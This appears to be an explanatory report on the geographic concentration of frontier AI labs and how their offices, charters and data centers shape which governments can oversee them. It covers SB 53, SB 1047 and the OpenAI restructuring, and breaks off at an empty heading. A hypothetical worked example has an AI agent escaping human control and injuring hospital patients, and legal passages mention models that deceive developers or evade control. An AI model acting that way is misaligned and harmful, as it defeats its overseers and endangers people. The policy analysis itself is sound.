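# The geographic concentration of frontier AI labs and its effects on oversight

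## Where are the frontier AI labs, and what exactly is concentrated there?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains such models. Most of these companies have their main offices in a few metropolitan areas. The San Francisco Bay Area has the most, and London, Paris, Seattle, Hangzhou and Beijing have one or two each. Economists call a metropolitan area a cluster when many firms in one industry, their staff and their investors are located there. Location matters for oversight because most government powers stop at a border, and a single lab can have its researchers, legal registration and computers in three different jurisdictions.

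Lawmakers who need a more precise definition of "frontier" usually count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and often set the threshold at 10^26. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for comparing AI computers, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 in about a month. The largest AI data center in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that studies such sites through satellite images and permits, estimated its computing power as equivalent to 1.475 million H100s. With every chip working on one model, Colossus 2 would reach the threshold in about two days. Such a threshold soon becomes outdated, and it may still exclude some smaller French and Chinese developers that people in the field count among the leaders.

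Ten leading developers, with their locations at the end of 2026:

| Developer | Main office | Place of incorporation | Some other offices | Largest known computing site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Delaware | New York, Seattle, London | Abilene, Texas |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Delaware | New York, London, Cambridge (Massachusetts) | New Carlisle, Indiana |
| Google DeepMind | London | Delaware (parent company, Alphabet) | Mountain View, California | Pryor, Oklahoma |
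| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Delaware | New York, Paris | New Albany, Ohio |
| xAI | Palo Alto, California | Texas (parent company, SpaceX) | Memphis | Memphis, Tennessee |
| Microsoft | Redmond, near Seattle | Washington | London | Atlanta area, Georgia |
| Mistral | Paris | France | London, Palo Alto | None in Epoch AI's data |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | China | Beijing | None in Epoch AI's data |
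| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Cayman Islands | Beijing | Zhangbei, Hebei province |
| Moonshot | Beijing | China | – | None in Epoch AI's data |

The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are based on documents from 2025 and 2026, except for some of the smaller offices, which come from Komo, a less reliable online directory. Most of the other addresses and registrations are long-standing, though companies occasionally move. ByteDance, the Beijing company that developed TikTok, also trains large models and would be the obvious company to add to the table.

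### Offices, charters, machines and users

Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, but about half its employees work elsewhere. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives a private mailbox on Market Street in San Francisco as the address of its principal executive offices. Many of its staff work nearby, around Howard Street, where the company leases roughly a million square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic signs another San Francisco office lease* (2026). In January 2026, 1,300 of its 2,500 employees, or 52%, worked locally, according to SFist's *Anthropic signs lease for entire 27-story downtown tower* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026) cited sources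 who said the company was then looking for at least 250,000 square feet in Manhattan. Anthropic later took a floor's worth of offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a group of more than 50.

The labs' computing hardware is in other places, and some of it belongs to other companies. Amazon owns the Indiana site that carries Anthropic's name. Epoch AI also names Anthropic as a user of both Colossus sites in Memphis, which belong to SpaceX, the owner of a direct competitor.

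OpenAI also has its office in one state and its charter in another. In a January 2026 filing with the state of California, OpenAI (2026) gave its address as 1455 3rd Street, San Francisco, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted its charter in "business-friendly Delaware". A nonprofit foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the company negotiated for nearly a year with the attorneys general of both states when it reorganized in 2025. The California Attorney General's resulting *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the headquarters of both the foundation and the company in California and leaves the directors' duties under Delaware law.

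xAI and its parent company are based in different states. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought the lab in February 2026. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists the parent's main office as 1 Rocket Road, Starbase, Texas. According to CoStar's *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions*, the AI business has its corporate home in Palo Alto, close to Silicon Valley's engineers, and its computers in Memphis, partly because land and power were available there. CRE Daily's *SpaceX IPO Puts Its US Expansion Real Estate in Focus* puts the AI business's floor space at nearly 200,000 square feet in Palo Alto and nearly 900,000 in three Memphis-area data centers. A rule based on the location of xAI's "headquarters" could point to either Texas or California, depending on whether its drafters meant the parent or the subsidiary.

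Across the industry, companies tend to put AI data centers where electricity is available, and many new sites are near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the Midwest and the South. Epoch AI covers 99 large AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Texas has the most sites (15), followed by Ohio and Virginia (7 each) and Nebraska and Iowa (4 each). California is not among these five. The power figures are estimates, and according to the notes to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The notes also warn that a data center can run many jobs at once. Outsiders can therefore see where a lab's computers are, but they usually cannot tell which building trained a given model and which ones only answer customers' questions, so the table above uses the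 term "computing sites" rather than "training sites".

Users are the most geographically spread out. In late 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. The United States has about 340 million people, so even if all of them used ChatGPT, more than half of its users would have lived elsewhere.

### Counting the Bay Area's share

Published estimates of the Bay Area's share range from about a quarter to almost two thirds, mostly because they measure different things and partly because some cover all of California.

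The fullest recent count of AI companies by location is from Site Selection, a magazine about where businesses locate. In 2026 it sorted by city the 500 highest-valued AI firms listed by PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment. San Francisco had 70, New York 44, Beijing 23 and London 19. The magazine printed only the leading cities. Eight of these are in the Bay Area and had 143 firms in total (29% of the 500), and including smaller places such as Berkeley would raise that slightly. California had 187 (37%) and the United States 340 (68%). Few of the 500 are frontier developers, though. The payments company Stripe, the design-software maker Canva and the game studio Epic Games all rank near the top, while Google, Meta and Microsoft are missing, presumably because the list leaves out publicly traded companies. Concentration is higher among the most valuable firms, with eight of the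 top ten in California.

*As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), from California Governor Gavin Newsom's office, gives a higher figure of 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, or 64%, but doesn't name the list it used. The figure fits the pattern in PitchBook's data, but the office has a political interest in the answer, and nobody can check the figure without knowing how the 50 were chosen.

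The clearest figures on job concentration come from Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster*, which found that nearly a quarter of US advertisements for generative-AI jobs in the year to July 2023 were for posts in the Bay Area, and that ten metropolitan areas together had over 60%. These figures count openings, which run ahead of employment, and they predate most of the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2025, Brookings compared 193 US regions on talent, innovation and adoption and put only the Bay Area in its top class, according to *Council Hosts Release of Landmark AI Report* from the Bay Area Council, the region's business lobby. This comparison ranks regions but does not give any region's share of jobs or other AI activity.

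Office space data is the most current evidence, but the companies that compile it sell to landlords. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reports a July 2026 finding by VTS, a property-software company, that a single San Francisco district accounted for a quarter of US demand for offices from AI firms. VTS counts the space that companies are looking for across 17 markets, before they sign anything. *Anthropic leases more office space in San Francisco* (Malone Méndez, 2026) cites a forecast by the property broker CBRE that the Bay Area will add more than 50,000 AI workers by 2030, and that AI offices there will grow from 5 million to 21 million square feet. The figure for current demand deserves more weight than the forecast because AI companies can cancel plans as fast as they make them.

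Funding is harder to locate. Anthropic has raised more than $130 billion, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Anthropic Inks 24K SF Kendall Square Lease*, so one San Francisco company can shift any regional total for AI funding, regardless of what happens to thousands of smaller start-ups. A company's location also doesn't show where its investors are based. In Epoch AI's list of owners, Seattle-based Amazon owns several of the sites that Anthropic uses. Japan's SoftBank owns two unfinished sites meant for OpenAI, in Ohio and Texas, and Abu Dhabi's G42 owns a third in the United Arab Emirates.

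### Why the labs sit close together

The standard explanation of why industries cluster is still the one the English economist Alfred Marshall gave in *Principles of Economics* (1890), with cutlers and potters in mind. One of the three causes he named is a shared pool of labor. People with a rare skill move to where several employers want it, and employers open where such people already live. This reduces the risk for both sides. An engineer whose company fails can find another job without moving, and a company that suddenly needs twenty engineers can hire them within weeks.

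Marshall's second cause is specialized suppliers. A specialist toolmaker needs orders from many factories to stay busy. For AI labs, the equivalents are recruiters, data-labeling companies, testing firms and lawyers who know the business. For example, both outside law firms on the cover of Anthropic's share filing worked on it from Silicon Valley offices, in Palo Alto and Redwood City. The third cause is the spread of knowledge. Marshall wrote that the secrets of a trade are "in the air" in an industrial district. People pick up methods from neighbors, former colleagues and rivals, often without anyone meaning to teach them.

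Venture capital and universities, which are not on Marshall's list, also matter in California. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, like to sit on boards and meet founders often, which is easier within driving distance. Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, train researchers and employ professors who advise companies or start them.

Of these factors, the labor pool fits the frontier labs best. In its 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI attributed its growth in large part to being in California, with its "talent and ideas". The company needed the state's consent then and had every reason to be gracious, but its rivals' choices also suggest that the labor pool matters, including xAI's decision to keep its AI business in Palo Alto under a Texan parent. Suppliers fit much less well. A cutler needed the grindstone in the same town, but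 a lab's computing, which is a huge expense, comes from Indiana, Texas and Tennessee over fiber-optic cable. SpaceX did not need local lawyers either, as its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) names outside counsel in Houston and New York.

The economist Steven Klepper, who studied carmakers in Detroit and chipmakers in Silicon Valley, argued instead that clusters grow mainly because employees of a successful firm leave to found their own companies and stay in the area, so one successful early company can give rise to a whole cluster. The Bay Area labs seem to fit this pattern. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, and Musk, who launched xAI, was one of OpenAI's founders, so three of the four Bay Area labs in the table trace back to OpenAI's founding in 2015. Marshall's account implies that a lab that left would lose something every year it was away, while Klepper's implies that part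 of the concentration is an accident of where OpenAI began and that a lab with enough money and staff might do nearly as well in another city. The two accounts are compatible, and there are too few labs to determine how much each explains.

Neither account means that a frontier lab has to be in the Bay Area. In 2023, according to Brookings, many people in the field expected freely available models to let anyone compete from anywhere. DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Mistral in Paris have since given that view some support. But Hangzhou and Beijing are technology hubs too. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and his team, whose work Brookings cited, found that over the previous 20 years most disruptive technologies had stayed highly concentrated where they started.

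### The same companies, measured three ways

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. They take each place's share of the total, square it and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index equals 1 if everything is in one place, and 1/n if n places have equal shares. Because the shares are squared, one large share raises the index more than several small shares with the same total.

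Count each of the ten developers once, by main office. The Bay Area has four (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI), Hangzhou has two, and London, Seattle, Paris and Beijing have one each:

H = 0.4² + 0.2² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24

Now count by place of incorporation, using the parent company where a lab has one. Delaware has four, China two, and Texas, Washington state, France and the Cayman Islands one each. The index is 0.24 again, but the map behind it is a different one. Google has joined the leading group, xAI has left it, and the leading place is now a small state on the East Coast where none of the four has its main office. (Many Chinese start-ups with foreign investors have a holding company offshore. If Moonshot belonged under the Cayman Islands, the sum would stay the same.)

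The sum for computing sites covers only the seven developers with a site in Epoch AI's data, so the other two measures need to be recalculated for the same seven. Each developer counts once, at its largest site. Most locations come directly from Epoch AI. Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data with addresses, places Alibaba's site in Hebei province, and Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* places Meta's in New Albany, Ohio.

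| Seven developers, counted by | Leading place | Its share | Index by metropolitan area, state or province | Index by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main office | Bay Area | 57% | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Place of incorporation | Delaware | 57% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Largest computing site | None (seven places tie) | 14% | 0.14 | 0.76 |

With a sample this small, the index is sensitive to definitions. The US Census Bureau treats San Francisco and San Jose as separate metropolitan areas, which would remove xAI from the leading group and lower the ten-company index for main offices from 0.24 to 0.18. Counting Google DeepMind at its parent's headquarters in Mountain View would instead raise the index from 0.24 to 0.32. Google spreads its machines over many sites, and its three in Ohio are together larger than the one in Oklahoma. Counting Google in Ohio, alongside Meta, raises the computing index from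 0.14 to 0.18. Weighting the seven sites by their estimated computing power has about the same effect, because Colossus 2 alone makes up 28% of the total. Under all of these definitions, computing has no center comparable to the Bay Area for main offices, and none of the seven sites is in the Bay Area.

The last column reverses the order. Computing is more scattered than incorporation or main offices by state or province, but by country it is as concentrated as incorporation and more concentrated than main offices. Six of the seven largest computing sites are in the United States, each in a different state, and one of those six serves London-based Google DeepMind.

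## Which governments have legal power over a lab, and how much does its location matter?

A lab whose charter, offices, computers and customers are in different places comes under several governments, each with different powers over it. A government whose laws cover a lab can't always enforce them. If a developer in Hangzhou broke a California law, a California judge might fine it, but the state would struggle to collect unless the developer had money or property in the United States.

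### Five kinds of connection

Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts apply the law of the state that chartered a company to its directors' duties and its shareholders' rights, even if the company has no office there. In Delaware, for example, judges can block a merger or order a company to open its books to shareholders, and the state's attorney general can ask them to revoke a charter that a company has abused. These powers do not allow Delaware to inspect a lab in San Francisco or regulate how it tests its models.

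The state where a lab's executives work has the people and records within reach. It can subpoena documents or testimony, search offices with a warrant and prosecute crimes committed there. Its employment law covers the staff, including any protection for employees who report dangers. It usually can't change what directors owe to shareholders, because the state where the company is chartered sets those duties.

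Research often happens in the same buildings, but it gives a government a separate legal basis for acting. A location-based rule applies to work a company does inside the territory, such as training or testing a model, so it can cover a model that the lab uses internally and never sells. A government could require notice before such work begins, inspect it or forbid it. However, a lab can avoid the rule by doing the work in another state or country.

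Local officials control land use, building safety and pollution at the sites that house a lab's computers. In Memphis, for example, the county health department decides on air permits for the gas turbines that power xAI's machines. Police with a warrant can seize equipment. But copies of a model can run in several states, so closing one building may stop a training run without taking the product offline. The building may also belong to another company, as Anthropic's Indiana site does, and an inspector can't tell what the chips are computing by looking at them.

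A market-based rule applies to companies that offer a product to people in the territory, wherever they made it. A government can demand tests or documents as a condition of sale, fine the seller or block the product. Italy's data protection authority used this kind of power at the end of March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The order did not stop OpenAI from developing models in San Francisco or selling them elsewhere.

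### Where a lab is "at home"

American courts also need power over the defendant, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. The leading case on its limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014). Twenty-two residents of Argentina had sued the German carmaker Daimler in California, alleging that its Argentinian subsidiary had helped the dictatorship of 1976–1983 kidnap, torture and kill workers. None of the alleged abuses took place in California, but Daimler had another subsidiary whose car sales there made up 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide sales.

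All nine justices ruled for Daimler, eight of them in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg. A court with *general* jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place, while a court with *specific* jurisdiction can hear only claims connected with what the company did in the state. Ginsburg wrote that a state's courts have general jurisdiction only if the company is "at home" there, which ordinarily means that it is incorporated or has its principal place of business in the state. In a footnote, she left room for exceptional cases in which a company is also at home somewhere else. Large sales in a state are not enough, because a company that operates in many places can't be at home in all of them.

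OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are therefore at home in Delaware and California. Microsoft is at home only in Washington state, where it is both chartered and headquartered. xAI is harder to place because it has a Texan parent and an AI business based in Palo Alto. Someone harmed by ChatGPT in Brazil could sue OpenAI in California or Delaware, although a judge there might send the case to a more convenient court. That person could not sue in Texas just because OpenAI's largest computing site is there, but a Texan harmed in Texas could sue there.

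Under *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it. The Supreme Court warned in that case that a mail drop would not count. Anthropic's *Form S-1* gives a mailbox address, but this makes no difference because the company runs its business from the same city.

Later decisions have given plaintiffs somewhat more choice about where to sue. In 2021, the Supreme Court let people sue Ford in the states where they lived and were injured, because Ford served those markets, even though it had first sold the cars involved elsewhere. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Court allowed Pennsylvania to treat a company's registration to do business there as consent to general jurisdiction.

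### What the Commerce Clause leaves to the states

*Daimler* limits which courts can hear a case, while the dormant Commerce Clause limits what rules a state can make for companies elsewhere. The Supreme Court inferred this doctrine from the US Constitution's grant to Congress of power over trade among the states, and it applies even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states without a very strong reason. A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

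In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement. California imports most of its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business elsewhere. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023).

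The justices split on the *Pike* test, but five voted to uphold Proposition 12. Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' objections to cruelty. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan accepted the test but saw no substantial burden. The law survived even though five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden and six thought judges could weigh burdens against benefits.

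Gorsuch noted that farmers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or leave its market. An AI lab has similar choices about its finished service, since it can usually tell which state a user is in and adjust the product there. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that courts have begun to judge such cases differently, and that President Trump's executive order against state AI laws relies on outdated assumptions about technological uniformity. But a lab usually trains one model for all its customers, and training a separate one for California would cost far more than keeping a separate supply of pork. A state that tells an out-of-state lab how to train therefore has a weaker legal case than one that regulates the service its residents use.

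The Court also didn't say how judges should treat conflicting state requirements. A lab can satisfy two different reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one, but it couldn't obey both a state that required a safeguard and a state that banned it. The Court also didn't overrule *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which struck down an Illinois law that applied to share sales between people with no connection to Illinois. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for four justices, suggested that "sweeping extraterritorial effects" could still count in the *Pike* balance.

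Critics of state AI laws rely on these gaps. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues that bills in California and New York would cost other states far more than they would benefit local people, and would burden small developers with no ties to either state. This argument is weaker against SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, argues more broadly that other parts of the Constitution also restrict state laws on out-of-state conduct.

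However, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, a federal court would be unlikely to strike down New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models. By the same analysis, a law that burdened outside developers but exempted local ones would probably fail. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds no such favoritism in the main state AI laws, so challengers would have to prove an undue burden.

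xAI made that claim in April 2026, when it sued over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the suit but did not mention interstate effects in its complaint, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the judge had ruled on a request to block it, so at the end of that month the Commerce Clause claim was still untested.

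California has one advantage over most other states in regulating frontier AI labs. Research in San Francisco takes place inside its borders, so the objection that a state is regulating out-of-state conduct mostly doesn't apply.

### How two attorneys general reviewed OpenAI

In 2025, Delaware and California obtained detailed safety commitments from OpenAI through charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and run only charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

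Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization on October 9, 2024. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

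Bonta relied on a California statute that makes him the supervisor of charitable assets. It covers nonprofits chartered in other states if they do business or hold assets in California. His authority was open to dispute. OpenAI (2025) wrote to him in May to answer a critics' petition, and listed among the petition's contested points the scope of his powers, the internal affairs doctrine and whether California or Delaware law applied. OpenAI and the two states reached agreement without a court ruling on these points.

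Both officials could have gone to court to oppose the plan. OpenAI needed to avoid a long delay because half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. In May 2025, after pressure from both officials, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Bonta's office signed its agreement on October 27, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object.

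The two states obtained largely the same terms on safety and governance:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
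- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least one more director has to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Jennings's announcement also lists advance notice of significant governance changes. The more detailed agreement with the California Attorney General requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Senior company officials have to be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter. The office can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review the transactions that need notice. A San Francisco court hears any disputes, and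 neither side can end the agreement alone.

The committee can take a model offline, but neither attorney general can do so directly. An attorney general who thought the committee had failed in its duty would have to persuade a judge. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' group Not For Private Gain, calls the new structure a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal but a step down from the original structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business directly. The group noted that the two boards had the same members, with one exception, and that a non-public document apparently sets out the committee's full powers. It also thought the fixed terms and regular meetings could lead to more oversight in practice than before.

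Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw many ways the company could end up in charge. The overlap between the two boards supports their doubts, because most of the nonprofit directors who are supposed to restrain the company also sit on its board.

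Like OpenAI, Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, but neither state's attorney general has the same power over it, because it has never been a charity or had one as its parent. A trust of outsiders can elect most of Anthropic's directors, but the company created this arrangement itself. If the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation neglect its public purpose, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them. OpenAI's nonprofit origins therefore mattered more than its location. California could have reviewed OpenAI even if it had been based elsewhere, since the statute requires only business or assets in the state.

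### Does SB 53 require a presence in California?

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Neither definition mentions California, and the revenue can come from anywhere. Read literally, the law would cover Mistral in Paris or DeepSeek in Hangzhou if they passed the thresholds.

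That reading is probably too broad. California courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to, as the state's supreme court explained in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, California will probably apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it does with other laws. On this view, the law covers a lab only if it has customers in California, whether or not it has an office there.

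A lab's location matters more for models it uses only internally. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state has a strong basis for regulating a model that a lab develops and uses in San Francisco, but little basis for regulating one that a lab develops and uses only in Seattle, even if that lab sells other models to Californians.

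SB 53's enforcement is weaker than its reach. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold. The law gives no agency the power to inspect a lab or order a model offline. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). As of July 2026, California had still not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, according to the same committee's analysis of a later bill, *SB 813* (2026).

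Location makes up for some of these weaknesses. California's attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas under general state law, and local courts can reach a San Francisco lab's records, officers and property. The state generally needs help from a court in Seattle or Paris to question an unwilling witness there.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has a Delaware charter, runs its business and research from San Francisco, trains its models in Texas and sells them in New York and Germany. It is a large frontier developer with no parent charity. One of its models, working as an agent for a customer, escapes human control and disrupts hospital networks in New York and Munich, injuring patients. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the reporting deadlines in SB 53.

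| Authority | Connection | What it could do | What it could not do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Charter | Hear shareholders' suits against the directors; revoke the charter if a judge finds abuse | Inspect the lab or recall the model | Weeks for an urgent hearing, often a year or more for a judgment |
| California | Main office and research | Subpoena records, search offices with a warrant, sue for penalties, ask a judge to restrict the model | Order the model offline without a judge | Report due within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; search or temporary court order within days |
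| Texas | Computers | Seize machines with a warrant, prosecute crimes committed there | Stop copies of the model in other states | Hours to days for a warrant |
| New York | Sales and injuries | Subpoena records, prosecute, ask a judge to stop sales in the state, hear victims' claims | Supervise the lab's research or training | Days for a temporary order, years for damages |
| Germany and the EU | Sales and injuries | Open a criminal investigation; restrict sales and fine the lab under the EU's AI Act | Search offices in the United States without American help | Days to open an investigation, weeks or months to restrict sales |
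| US federal government | The whole country | Search, seize and prosecute under federal law, restrict exports | Impose a general licensing system without a law from Congress | Hours to days |

The lab could switch off the service in minutes, faster than any of these governments could. Texas could take the most drastic physical action of any state by seizing the training machines, but the model might keep running for customers from another building. New York's victims could sue in their own state or in California or Delaware. The German victims could also sue in California or Delaware, because the lab is legally "at home" in both states.

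California might not be the first government notified. The lab must send the 24-hour notice to whichever authority suits the incident, which could be the police in New York. If the model had shut down the hospitals' billing systems and hurt nobody, SB 53 might not have required a report. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the fourth covers models that deceive their developers in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

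If the lab moved its offices and research staff to Seattle, five of the six rows would stay almost the same. California would lose nearly all its power, because this lab has no customers there. A lab that offers its product to everyone in the United States would have customers in California, so after the same move the state would keep roughly the powers that New York has in the table, and SB 53 would still apply to the models the lab sells. But California would lose its direct access to the staff, the records and the unreleased models.

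## What has California done as the labs' home state?

As of early December 2026, California has one law in force that deals specifically with severe risks from frontier models, SB 53. It also enacted two laws in September on organizations that audit AI systems, but state agencies have until 2027 to implement them. A state report from November recommends much stronger powers, including the power to order a model offline. The report has no legal force, and several of its ideas resemble those in a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

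### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could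 have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, which is $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

The local industry was divided. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the start-up investors a16z and Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators dropped a planned new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, and so did more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs, though many of their employers were lobbying against it. Eight of California's members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who represent parts of Silicon Valley, took the unusual step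 of writing to Newsom about a state bill. They called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He thought smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a risky setting. These are arguments for a different and in some respects broader law, but the veto left California without a frontier AI law for another year.

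### "Trust but verify"

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked three academics and policy experts to help the state develop guardrails for AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed an approach called "trust but verify". The state would trust labs to design their own safety measures, because they know the most about their models, but would require them to disclose enough for others to check. The draft had recommended evaluations by independent outsiders, and suggested that the state consider protecting whistleblowers and setting up a system for reporting dangerous capabilities to the government,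 according to CalMatters. Wiener used the report to write a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer's published safety framework enforceable and requires the developer to review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, when it would add safeguards and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the developer changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,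 or evades control.

The state does not decide how much risk is acceptable or approve the framework. A lab could therefore break the law by falling short of a strict framework, even if it would have complied with a weaker one.

Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they still have to publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Except in some emergencies, the notices go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Cal OES has to leave penalties to the attorney general.

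The final law lost most of the "verify" half of the approach. Legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty, and took out a power that could have kept the law up to date. In July 2025, the bill still allowed the attorney general to change the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the enacted version, the state's Department of Technology only recommends new definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the Legislature has to pass another bill to adopt them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers.

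### What SB 53 has produced so far

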